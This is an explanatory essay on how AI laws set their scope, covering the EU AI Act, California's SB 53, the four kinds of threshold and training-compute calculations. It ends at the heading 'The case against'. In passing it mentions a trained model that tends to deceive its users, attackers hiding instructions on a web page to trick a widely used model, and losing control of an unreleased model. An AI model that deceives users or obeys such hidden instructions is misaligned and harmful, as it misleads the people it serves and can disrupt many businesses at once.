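A legislature that words a definition exactly must still decide which developers it should cover. Suppose a country has 100 AI developers, 5 of them dangerous, and complying with a proposed law costs each covered developer $2 million. A broad definition covers 40 developers, including all 5 dangerous ones, while a narrow one covers 6, including 4 of the dangerous ones.

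If covering each dangerous developer avoids $30 million of harm, the narrow definition is the better choice, even though regulators would know that it leaves out one dangerous developer. It avoids $120 million of harm at a cost of $12 million, for a net gain of $108 million. The broad definition avoids $150 million of harm but costs $80 million, for a net gain of $70 million.

Replacing the narrow definition with the broad one would cover 34 more developers, at a cost of $68 million, to catch one more that is dangerous. This is worthwhile only if catching that developer prevents more than $68 million of harm.

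| Harm avoided per dangerous developer covered | Net gain, broad definition | Net gain, narrow definition | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | −$70 million | −$4 million | No law |
| $30 million | $70 million | $108 million | Narrow |
| $68 million | $260 million | $260 million | Either |
| $200 million | $920 million | $788 million | Broad |

People who agree about everything else in the example can therefore want a broad law, a narrow law or no law, depending on how much harm they expect. If a catastrophe would cost $2 billion, and covering a developer would prevent it for certain, then $68 million corresponds to a 3.4% chance of catastrophe from each dangerous developer. Someone who puts the chance at 1% should prefer the narrow definition, and someone who puts it at 5% should prefer the broad one. Frontier AI doesn't have a long enough accident record to show which of them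 is right. When they argue in a hearing about whether "frontier model" is too broad a term, much of their disagreement is about that probability, which redrafting the definition can't resolve.

A better proxy can shrink the disagreement. A definition that covered 10 developers and caught all 5 dangerous ones would beat the broad definition at any level of harm, and it would beat the narrow one whenever the harm avoided exceeded $8 million per dangerous developer. The person who said 1% and the person who said 5% would both vote for it. Cutting the cost of compliance from $2 million to $500,000 would also help, because the broad definition would then overtake the narrow one at $17 million. A law with light duties can therefore reasonably cover more companies, and a legislature that later adds heavy duties should reconsider whom the law covers.

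The example assumes that the lawmaker knows how many developers are dangerous, which nobody can know in advance. It also assumes that the duties prevent all of the harm. If they prevented only half, the chance of catastrophe needed to justify the broad definition would double to 6.8%.

### "AI system" in the EU AI Act

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) sets out six requirements for a legal definition. It should not be over-inclusive or under-inclusive, and it should be precise. People without expert knowledge should in principle be able to understand it. Applying it should take little effort and only information that people typically have, and it should remain usable as technology advances. Several of these requirements come from higher law. For example, the European Union may not legislate further than its objectives require, and American courts can strike down a statute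 so vague that people have to guess at its meaning.

Schuett then tested existing definitions of AI against these requirements and found that they clearly met only flexibility, which is the easiest one for a vague definition to meet. A definition based on achieving goals in the world covers game-playing programs, which need no regulation. It could also exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably spot pedestrians, because such a car doesn't achieve its goals. Definitions that compare machines with human intelligence rely on a term whose meaning is disputed. He concluded that lawmakers should not use "AI" to set the scope of a law, and should instead name the techniques, uses or abilities that cause the risk they care about.

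Most lawmakers have not taken this advice. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel, 2025) collected 100 definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used definitions broad enough to cover a sundial or a dollar-store calculator, and a third did not define AI. Weitzel doubts that any single definition would be useful in every field, and suggests that legislators decide for each field whether to err towards covering too much or too little.

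Egleston and Twiggs (2024) observe in *Lack of AI definition gives lawmakers difficult task* that the EU AI Act aims to stay "agile" in how it defines AI. Article 3(1) of the Act describes an AI system as a machine-based system that is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. For explicit or implicit objectives, the system infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments.

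Most of this definition excludes very little. All software is machine-based. "Varying levels of autonomy" includes systems with hardly any autonomy. A system "may" adapt, so one that never changes still qualifies. Objectives can be implicit, so it is hard to think of a program without one, and almost any output influences some environment, even if it only changes what appears on a screen. Only the word "infers" separates AI from a payroll program, and the Act's recitals (its explanatory preamble) say that the definition should not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people.

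The Commission's 2021 proposal was more definite. It covered software built with techniques listed in an annex, so a firm could check its own techniques against the list. But the list included statistical methods in general, which would have covered much ordinary office software, and a new technique would have fallen outside it until someone amended the annex. The final Act replaced the list with a definition based on inference. In Diver's terms, the legislature gave up transparency in the hope of better congruence.

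In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines that restored some of the transparency, though they do not bind the courts. They divide the definition into seven elements and treat inference as the one that mainly distinguishes AI from simpler software. They also describe several kinds of software that fall outside the definition, including programs that sort and filter a database, chess programs that search through moves using hand-written rules for judging positions, and programs that forecast tomorrow's temperature by simply averaging last week's.

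The guidelines are weakest on old statistical methods. They accept that linear and logistic regression, which fit a simple formula to past data, can infer. But they exclude systems that use such methods to speed up or approximate established optimisation techniques, on the ground that these systems do only basic data processing. Most people would probably agree that such systems are not AI, but the exclusion is hard to justify from the Act's wording, which covers systems that infer, regardless of how sophisticated the inference is. This leaves a bank that scores loan applicants with logistic regression unsure whether the Act covers its system, which matters because the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use.

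The law firm CMS, in *"AI systems" within the meaning of the AI Act*, says that the legislature's indications of what counts as AI can only be a "rough guide". The more closely a technology matches them, the more likely it is to qualify. The definition therefore works as a standard. A lawyer can use it to give a client a sensible opinion, but the client has to pay for that opinion.

How much this matters depends on the duties that come with being classed as an AI system. The Act's heavier duties apply to particular uses and to the most capable general-purpose models, so a firm with a harmless program may bear only the cost of finding out whether the definition covers it. But a very large number of European businesses have to find out, and Kaplow's reasoning favours a rule in that situation.

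### "Foundation model" in SB 53

California's legislators started from nearly the same words. SB 53, as published on the legal research site Counsel Stack, defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an engineered or machine-based system that varies in its autonomy and can infer how to generate outputs. This is the broadest of three nested definitions in the law, and on its own it would be a poor basis for regulating catastrophes. The definition of a foundation model adds three conditions, and the definition of a frontier model adds the compute threshold.

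All three conditions are loose. The Act does not specify how broad a "broad data set" must be, how much "generality of output" a model needs, or how wide "a wide range of distinctive tasks" is. Suppose a company trains a model on the genomes of every sequenced organism. That data set might seem broad to a biologist but narrow to a linguist. The model can design enzymes, vaccines and crops, but it is unclear whether these count as a wide range of distinctive tasks.

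Nearly every developer can ignore these questions, because the law covers only models that meet both the loose conditions and the exact threshold. A company whose model falls below 10^26 operations is outside the definition, however broad its data. Only a company above the threshold needs to ask what "broad" means, and it can afford a lawyer if it can afford that much computing. If meeting any one condition had been enough, the law would have covered every small developer of a general chatbot, and developers of specialised models would have had to argue about what counts as broad.

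The loose conditions rarely affect whether the law covers the models that companies now train on this scale, because most are plainly general. They would matter more if somebody trained a very large specialised model. A model that only steers cars would fail the conditions, and it should, since it can't help anyone build a weapon. But the developer of the genome model could also argue that it lacks "generality of output" because it produces only biological sequences, and might well win. The law would then exempt a model that could be directly relevant to one of the catastrophes the law was written to prevent.

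A numerical threshold also leaves some room for judgment. SB 53 counts the computing a developer uses for later fine-tuning and other material changes to a model, and somebody has to decide which changes are material. Still, engineers can settle most cases from their own records.

### "Catastrophic risk", element by element

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk determines what a developer's safety framework covers. New York uses nearly the same wording. The definition mixes exact figures with open-ended terms, and some of its limits are easy to miss.

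The risk must be "foreseeable and material". Companies that have published warnings about their own models will struggle to deny foreseeability, as they would in a negligence case. Materiality is harder to judge because the Act sets no probability threshold. A one-in-ten chance of fifty-one deaths is surely material and a one-in-a-billion chance surely isn't, but a developer could leave a one-in-a-thousand risk out of its framework as immaterial and have a respectable argument for doing so.

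The risk can come from developing, storing, using or deploying the model. This covers a model the company has never released, which matters because thieves could steal it or the company's own staff could lose control of it.

The model must "materially contribute" to the harm, but it needn't be the main cause. If a terrorist builds a weapon with a model's help, the model can have contributed materially even though the terrorist also needed materials, money and a laboratory. Courts would have to decide how much help is enough.

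The harm thresholds, more than fifty people or more than $1 billion, are exact, although the section does not define "serious injury". Property includes intangible property, so destroyed data could count. The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up over separate incidents. If criminals used a model to commit a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold. A computer worm that shut down hospitals in forty cities over three weeks might count as one incident or many.

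Under the list of qualifying incidents, expert-level help from a model counts if a person is making one of the listed weapons, but apparently not if the person is carrying out a cyberattack. A cyberattack qualifies only if the model itself conducts it without meaningful human oversight.

In the Larkfield example, a criminal used the company's model to wreck $2 billion of grid equipment. If the criminal directed the model closely, it acted with meaningful human oversight, and the attack would seem to fall outside the definition despite the size of the loss. A framework that covered only catastrophic risk in the statutory sense would not have to mention such an attack. The list also includes conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. It is unclear how a court would apply "murder" to a model, because murder normally requires a certain state of mind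 and the Act does not specify whether the court should look for one in the software or imagine a human who had it.

Finally, SB 53 excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from lawful federal activity. The second is harm from a combination of programs to which the frontier model did not materially contribute, which mostly repeats the definition. The third is risk from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". Requiring a source other than a foundation model is good drafting, because otherwise each company could point to a competitor's chatbot that already gave out the same dangerous information, and every careless release would strengthen that excuse. The phrase "substantially similar form" will cause more trouble, because the steps for making a toxin might be scattered across thirty published papers, and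 a model that gathers them into one clear protocol has arguably provided something new.

All this would be alarming in a criminal statute, but it is easier to accept in a law that mainly tells companies which risks to write about, since a company in doubt can include the risk. It becomes a problem if a company decides to leave a risk out. A legislature would also need to refine the definition before attaching heavy penalties or a ban on release to it.

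### Starting with principles and moving to rules

Drafters who don't yet know exactly what to require can add the detail later. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that governments start with high-level principles for frontier developers, such as a requirement that systems be safe and secure, and move towards specific rules as practice settles. A specific rule might require developers to test for dangerous abilities by following a named protocol. Schuett and colleagues warn that such rules can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking.

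Schuett and colleagues also propose that regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply with the principles, and that governments urgently build up the expertise to do this. They accept that some requirements could be rules from the start. Diver's account suggests which ones, because he expects clear rules where people can easily hide a violation. A developer can easily hide a late incident report or a missing test record, so a deadline for reports and a list of records to keep would be sensible rules even now.

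The proposal lists the assumptions behind its case for starting with principles. Risks change quickly, and many safety practices are new. Developers are best placed to invent better practices, but their incentives don't match the public interest. Regulators have limited expertise and information, and are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. The proposal says that anyone who rejects these assumptions may have reason to prefer more rules.

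The proposal assumes that regulators know too little to write a testing protocol but enough to reject a bad one. These assumptions are in slight tension, because an official who can't write a protocol may also know too little to tell a company that its protocol is bad, especially when the company has a hundred engineers ready to defend it. Judging a plan is usually easier than writing one, so the assumptions could both hold, but only if governments hire people who can do the judging. SB 53 adopts only part of the proposal. It leaves the content of safety frameworks largely to developers, as the proposal would at first, but gives no official the power to reject a bad framework.

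Critics of vague principles object most to the assumption that developers can handle uncertainty. Large companies can, but the expense is harder for small ones to absorb. If legal advice on what "safe and secure" means costs $1 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of its revenue on it, while a company with $10 million spends 10%. Large companies also meet the regulator more often, so their existing practices are likely to shape the first official guidance, and smaller rivals may then have to copy methods designed for larger companies' products.

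The objection is strong against a law that applies vague principles to everybody. It is weaker against the frontier statutes, since in California the heavier duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Detailed rules can favour large companies too, because they can hire people to read 200 pages of requirements and lobbyists to influence them. A small developer most needs to know quickly and cheaply that the law doesn't apply to it. An exact test of scope can provide that, even if the duties on the developers it covers remain vague for years.

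## Choosing what triggers the law: a use, a model's abilities, its reach or the company behind it

Legislators can choose among several measures when they write an exact test of who must obey a law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned when he vetoed SB 1047, groups them into four kinds of threshold, each with a precedent in older law.

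A *developer-level* threshold measures the company, for example by its number of employees. American rules on recording workplace injuries partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees. A *cost-level* threshold measures the money or computing power used to train the model. A *model-level* threshold tests what the model can do, such as how well it finds weaknesses in software, much as inspectors test a toy for lead. An *impact-level* threshold measures the effect on the public, usually by counting users. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

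Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to start from the purpose of the law. If they want to protect start-ups, they should measure the size of the business, and if they fear misuse of a dangerous ability, they should test for that ability. Legislators may need a different trigger if companies and officials disagree about how to measure the first one, or if outsiders cannot check it. Bommasani and colleagues mention an earlier New York law that left companies to decide whether it applied to them, and many did nothing.

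Triggers also differ in when a developer can tell whether they apply. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, because it has to budget for the chips. It can properly test a model's abilities only after training, and count users only after release. A duty to screen training data for dangerous material is of little use if the developer finds out a year after release that the duty applied.

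### Regulating uses

All four thresholds apply to models or their developers. A legislature could instead regulate what people do with AI, on the argument that harm comes from how it is used. One firm might use a model to summarise meetings while another uses the same model to screen job applicants, and only the second use can wrongly keep someone out of work.

Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* explains that the EU AI Act classes systems as high-risk by their intended use, with education, credit scoring and critical infrastructure among the examples. A bank knows before it buys a system whether it will use it to score borrowers, so it can tell in advance whether the high-risk rules will apply. It will also have longer to prepare, because the EU has postponed those rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products,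 according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

The policy analyst Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan doubt that use-based rules are light, although supporters say these rules leave developers free to experiment. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of HB 1709, a broad bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and many business users of AI to write risk plans and impact assessments for any system that could materially affect a person's access to jobs, banking, insurance and other services. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm affects who sees the advertisement. The employer in the paper is a small business, which Ball and Ramakrishnan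 acknowledge the bill would have exempted, but a larger employer would have had the same problem. A judge might have rejected this reading as absurd, but a cautious company would still have paid for legal advice.

The other difficulty is that nobody can list everything people will do with a general model. Mondaq compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft, and a powerful general model to a jet engine that could go into many aircraft, civilian or military. Its example is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose skill at finding security flaws seems to come from a broader skill at understanding and changing software. Listing "cyberattack" as a high-risk use would do little to prevent attacks, because they are already crimes and the people who commit them would not file impact assessments.

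Some dangers also arise before anyone uses the product. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if training gives a model a tendency to deceive people, its users will seldom be able to detect it and may be the people deceived. Regulating a list of uses therefore works best against harms from decisions that legislators can name in advance, such as unfair lending, and does little about the catastrophes on the American list.

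### Regulating abilities

A model's abilities are more closely tied to the danger. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of a model that helps scientists design medicines and might also help terrorists design toxins. But they call ability an imperfect proxy for risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared.

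The EU AI Act formally uses ability to decide which general-purpose models to regulate most heavily. Under *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators judge with appropriate technical tools, including benchmarks. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, notes that the Act defines these capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models rather than by a fixed figure. The definition therefore stays current as models improve, without an amendment, but a developer has to know how good its competitors' models are as well as its own. The think tank wants Congress to have a federal testing centre write a similar US definition, based on abilities relevant to the risks that frontier laws address.

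An ability test gives late and uncertain notice that a law applies to a model. Suppose a law covered any model that could complete at least half of a set of 100 hacking tasks. A model might complete 41 when testers allow an hour for each task and 58 when they allow ten hours, so whether the law covered it would depend on the time limit they chose. Completing the tasks proves that a model has the ability, but failing them is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the testers may have given it poor instructions or lacked the right software tools to connect to it.

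Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if a developer's duties begin when it discovers a dangerous ability, it has a reason not to look for one. This objection is serious because much of what the public knows about these dangers comes from developers' own tests. A legislature could respond by requiring tests of every model above some size, or by having a government institute do the testing, but it would then need another trigger to decide which models to test.

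The EU uses training compute for that purpose. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 operations. According to the Act's preamble, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, developers can tell early that a model will exceed this threshold because training takes considerable planning and they allocate the compute in advance. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the test or after learning that it will. It may argue at the same time that the model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

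The Commission can also classify a model that falls below the compute threshold. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It must decide whether the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the models that Article 51 already covers, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Bommasani and colleagues list these as including:

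- the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and the size of the data set
- the estimated cost, time and energy of training
- results on benchmarks and other tests of capability
- the model's reach, in business customers and registered end users

After six months, the developer may ask the Commission to reconsider, but only with new and detailed reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models it has classified as posing systemic risk.

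Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider but not how much weight each item deserves. In the terms of the rules-and-standards debate, Europe applies a rule above 10^25 operations, where companies can look up their position, and a standard below it, where they depend on an official's judgment. That discretion makes it possible to regulate a small, dangerous model, which justifies the uncertainty if officials find such models in time. The panel has 60 members, and The Brussels Times reports that it has held its first meeting. But the Commission's power covers only *general-purpose* models, so a small model that could only design viruses might fall outside Article 51, however good it was at designing them.

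### Regulating reach

Annex XIII also treats reach as a source of risk in its own right. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users have access to it. Wide use can make an ordinary flaw serious. If one model screens job applicants for half the employers in a country, a slight bias against older workers could lead all those employers to reject the same people. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an outside study for the Commission, gives bias as an example of a risk that becomes systemic when many people use a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a similar security risk. An attacker who finds a way to trick a widely used model, perhaps by hiding instructions on a web page, could disrupt many businesses at once, even if the model has no dangerous abilities.

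User counts are easy to understand, but they can measure the wrong thing. A model that 10,000 florists use to write greeting cards would meet the business-user threshold, while one that forty power companies use to balance their grids would not. Developers of models that anyone can download often don't know how many people run them. A start-up may not know that the law covers it until its product succeeds, while a company that adds a model to an app with 100 million users can predict on the first day whether it will be covered.

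Reach is a poor measure of the risk of catastrophe, which the American laws address, because one terrorist with access to the right model might be enough to cause one. A developer may even limit a model's reach because the model is dangerous. According to Mondaq, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to selected partners because it feared misuse. A test based on reach makes more sense in Europe, where systemic risk covers more than catastrophes.

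### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base frontier laws on the company, arguing that "the model" is no longer a stable thing to regulate. Developers now combine several models with other software, and the combination may be far more capable than any one of them. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, though none would trigger a law on large models. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that companies update their models almost weekly and that future models may learn continuously while people use them. If a law requires a safety report for each new model, a company's lawyers have to decide which updates count as new models. Requiring a report every three months on everything the company is building and running would avoid that question.

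Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some of the risk comes from how a company behaves. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire somebody who sabotages its safety systems. It might use a model to trade on financial markets without releasing it. Two models could also be dangerous in combination, if one can act independently but lacks knowledge of dangerous biology and the other has that knowledge but little ability to act. A law based on assessing each model separately could miss all of these risks.

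They compare drug regulation with bank regulation. Once a pill has left the factory, a lapse at the manufacturer usually won't make it more dangerous, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A failure in a bank's controls can quickly make a sound financial product risky, which is why American regulators supervise the bank. A widely used AI service is like the financial product, because its safety depends on what the company does every day.

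Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. A company can tell from its own budget whether the law applies to it, possibly before it has designed the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect attempts to avoid the test by splitting the spending among subsidiaries, but banking regulators already treat companies under common control as one, and evasion would be easy to notice because there are so few frontier developers.

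The idea has spread beyond their paper. A proposal in Lawfare would require all frontier developers to follow the rules of a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that the government supervises and whose rules have the force of law. But someone would still have to define "frontier developer", so regulating companies leaves the problem of deciding which companies the law covers.

Bommasani and colleagues oppose using ordinary measures of company size as a trigger. They argue that small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, and that even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by number of employees. Measures of the whole business can also cover a very large company from another industry that is only trying out AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger mostly avoids this problem because it counts only spending on general AI. It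 would still cover a company that spent $1 billion and produced a mediocre, harmless model, though such a company could afford the paperwork.

Small developers with dangerous models are harder to deal with. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and that they have no "very good answer" for how the law should handle those models. They maintain that the leading companies would still need special rules. Ball estimates elsewhere that an ability that is expensive today will cost about a tenth as much within roughly a year. If he is right, watching the largest companies gives governments an early look at abilities that many others will soon have. But about a year after the leaders reach an ability, a test based on spending could miss some of the companies that have it.

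### Separate jobs for compute, capability and risk

Koessler and colleagues propose a different use for each kind of threshold. Compute is a poor guide to danger but is easy to measure early, so it should be a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. The results of capability tests should then determine when a developer needs more safeguards or has to pause. Ideally, that decision would be based on a *risk threshold*, a limit on the probability and severity of harm. American aviation rules, for example, allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

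Nobody can estimate AI risks nearly that well, so Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator decides that no model may raise the yearly chance of a biological attack by more than 0.01 percentage points. Analysts then work out how an attack might happen. If they expect ten groups a year to try, the model can raise each group's chance of success by no more than about 0.001 percentage points. Finally, they look for the level of biological skill at which a model would exceed that limit, and the developer must add safeguards before its models reach that level.

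If there were one group instead of ten, the same limit would allow ten times as much help per group, and no one knows how many groups there are. The calculation cannot determine where the capability threshold belongs, but the people who set the threshold must state their assumptions to use it. Koessler and colleagues find that companies have mostly considered whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and have neglected how likely that harm is, which can make their thresholds too strict. They also warn that a company that must meet a risk limit has an incentive to produce low risk estimates. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to decide how much risk society should accept.

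A law's trigger therefore has to identify, early and cheaply, which developers should run the more expensive tests. It need not determine whether a model is too dangerous to release.

### Why the state laws use two tests

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois combine a test of the model with a test of the company. This section uses four imaginary developers to show how California's compute threshold works together with the revenue test for its heavier duties.

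| Developer | Compute above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory with a very large general model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supermarket chain that trains small models to predict demand | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Start-up that trains an unremarkable large model after computing gets cheaper | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Start-up whose small general model is expert in virology | No | No | No | No |

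A law that requires both tests to be met would cover only the laboratory. A law that accepts either one would also cover the supermarket chain and the first start-up, which pose little danger, and would still miss the virology model. Requiring both is therefore better for heavy duties, at least while the leading laboratories are the main concern. However, a start-up with a large and dangerous model would escape those duties until its revenue grew.

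A compute threshold used to separate rich companies from everyone else, so it achieved much of what a test based on the company would. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes how developers once improved their models mainly by training them on a larger scale, which took so many chips and so much energy that regulators could see which companies were doing it. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies can cross the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that critics of SB 1047 raised this problem, and that its drafters responded by adding a minimum training cost.

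A compute threshold can also trigger duties that cover a company's internal activities, as in California, where safety frameworks must also cover unreleased models. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested that a law might combine a model trigger with duties on the company's wider activities. They thought this could be a sensible step towards regulating companies directly, but warned that it would keep some of the weaknesses of a model trigger.

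The EU has no company test. Article 51 applies to a model whatever its developer earns, so a small firm that trains one with more than 10^25 operations has to notify the Commission, just as Google would. Only the EU's law could cover the virology start-up in the table, and only if the Commission designated its model. Officials would first have to learn that the model existed and have somebody test it, and the start-up has no duty to tell them unless the model already meets the high-impact test.

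## Setting a threshold by training compute

The EU, California and New York all start from training compute, but the EU sets its threshold at 10^25 operations and the two states set theirs at 10^26. A developer can usually tell whether its model exceeds each threshold by multiplying three numbers. It is harder to determine which operations to count and how well the total indicates danger.

### Counting the operations

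A language model learns from *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, by adjusting its parameters. For most such models,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer does per parameter for each token. Multiplying by the parameter and adding the result to a running total takes two. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

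Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The total is

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25

This is six times the EU threshold but only 60% of California's. The formula also reproduces the figure Meta published for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024. Meta trained the model's 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

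Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these *active* parameters belong in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, but only about 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the EU threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model far above the threshold.

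The formula covers *pre-training*, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now usually follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems in areas such as mathematics or programming and is adjusted to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. If the developer of the 500-billion-parameter model spends another 5 × 10^25 operations on this, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26. The model is then above California's threshold only if the law counts this later training as well as pre-training.

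Reinforcement learning also raises the question of whether to count the compute used to write attempts. A model uses about two operations per active parameter to write each token of an attempt, and about six to learn from it. If the model learns from everything it writes, writing the attempts takes a quarter of the 5 × 10^25 operations. A developer that left out that quarter would report a total of 9.75 × 10^25, just under California's threshold.

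Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware they use. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its full rated speed. At that speed, the pre-training run above would take one chip about 320,000 weeks. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they average 40% of the rated speed, the run takes about 800,000 chip-weeks, or 50,000 chips for sixteen weeks. A developer that multiplied those 800,000 chip-weeks by the full rated speed would get 1.5 × 10^26 operations and wrongly report the model as a frontier model.

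When Heim and Koessler wrote, there was no standard method for measuring training compute, but they thought the details mattered little because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30% error equals less than three months of growth. An error that size is minor for a regulator looking at the whole industry, but it could still decide whether the law applies to a company whose model is near the threshold.

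### What each law includes

SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes. The 500-billion-parameter model is therefore a frontier model in California once its developer finishes the reinforcement learning. The compute used to generate the attempts probably counts too, since reinforcement learning requires them. New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 figure and has largely the same scope, so a developer would be unwise to leave later training out of its New York total.

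The EU's list is longer. Heim and Koessler quote Recital 111 of the AI Act, which counts all computing used to make a model more capable before release. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning and generating *synthetic data*, which is training material written by another model or an earlier version of the same one. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models follow the same principle, broadly counting computing that improves the model but not computing that only tests it. Developers can estimate the total from either the hardware or the model's design, provided they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

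Heim and Koessler argued for counting only pre-training compute, for three reasons. Research linking compute to ability had measured pre-training alone. Later training usually used about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14%. And downstream firms often fine-tune a model many times, so someone would have to keep recalculating the total. The second reason is now much weaker. In the worked example, reinforcement learning adds 83% to the pre-training compute, so a law that excluded it would leave out nearly half the total. The third is still a good reason not to make every firm that adjusts a model repeat the count. A later section covers those firms.

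Even a threshold that counts all training compute can miss large gains in ability, because some later training is very effective but uses little compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can raise a model's abilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. At the upper end, a model trained with 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26, although its count had hardly changed.

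| Model | Training operations | Above 10^25 (EU) | Above 10^26 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, pre-training | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B, pre-training | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Example model, pre-training only | 6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Example model with reinforcement learning | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The thresholds also have different legal effects. California and New York use 10^26 as part of the definition of the models they regulate, so a developer whose foundation model exceeds it cannot avoid the law by proving the model harmless. In the EU, exceeding 10^25 creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can try to rebut. CSIS finds that the EU rules cover more models than any American state law.

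The same compute threshold can carry light duties in one law and heavy ones in another. President Biden's revoked executive order required developers of models above 10^26 to tell the government about them and share safety test results. A Senate bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, uses the same threshold but would require developers to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, they would also have to hand over code, training data and the model itself on request, and violators would face steep daily fines. If a harmless model were covered by mistake, its developer would have had some extra paperwork under Biden's order, but the Senate bill could delay the product.

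### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler call training compute the most suitable measure currently available for identifying models that need closer scrutiny, mainly because it tracks ability. As developers have used more compute, their models' errors in predicting text have fallen along fairly regular curves, known as *scaling laws*. Models that predict text better tend to be better at other tasks, including some useful to criminals. People also use and rely on capable models more, so their failures do more damage.

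The link between compute and danger therefore has several steps, each weaker than the one before. Scaling laws predict a model's errors on text quite well. They are much worse at predicting whether it can write a computer worm, and they don't measure how many people want one. Heim and Koessler accept this and call compute a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm.

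Compute makes up for some of this crudeness by being easy to measure. A developer can estimate it early enough to guard the model against theft or plan safety tests. Outsiders can check it without learning how the model works, because a cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long. For example, an official who doubts a developer's claim to have used only 8 × 10^25 operations could ask to see the bills for the rented chips.

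Evading a compute threshold is also fairly hard, according to Heim and Koessler, because a developer that trains with less compute usually gets a weaker model. This argument is weaker for small reductions. A company planning to use 1.1 × 10^26 operations could cut its training compute by a tenth, to 9.9 × 10^25, and probably have a model that is almost as good. If it stayed below the threshold year after year, it would fall further behind as its competitors trained with more compute.

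Compute costs money, so a high threshold spares most small developers. Suppose an A100 chip costs $1.50 an hour to rent and averages 40% of its rated speed. A start-up with $1 million to spend could then buy about 3 × 10^23 operations, around 3% of the EU threshold and 0.3% of California's. Reaching 10^25 would cost about $33 million, and reaching 10^26 about $330 million. These costs fall as chips improve, but thousands of firms can still tell from their budgets, without legal advice, that they are below the threshold.

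### The case against

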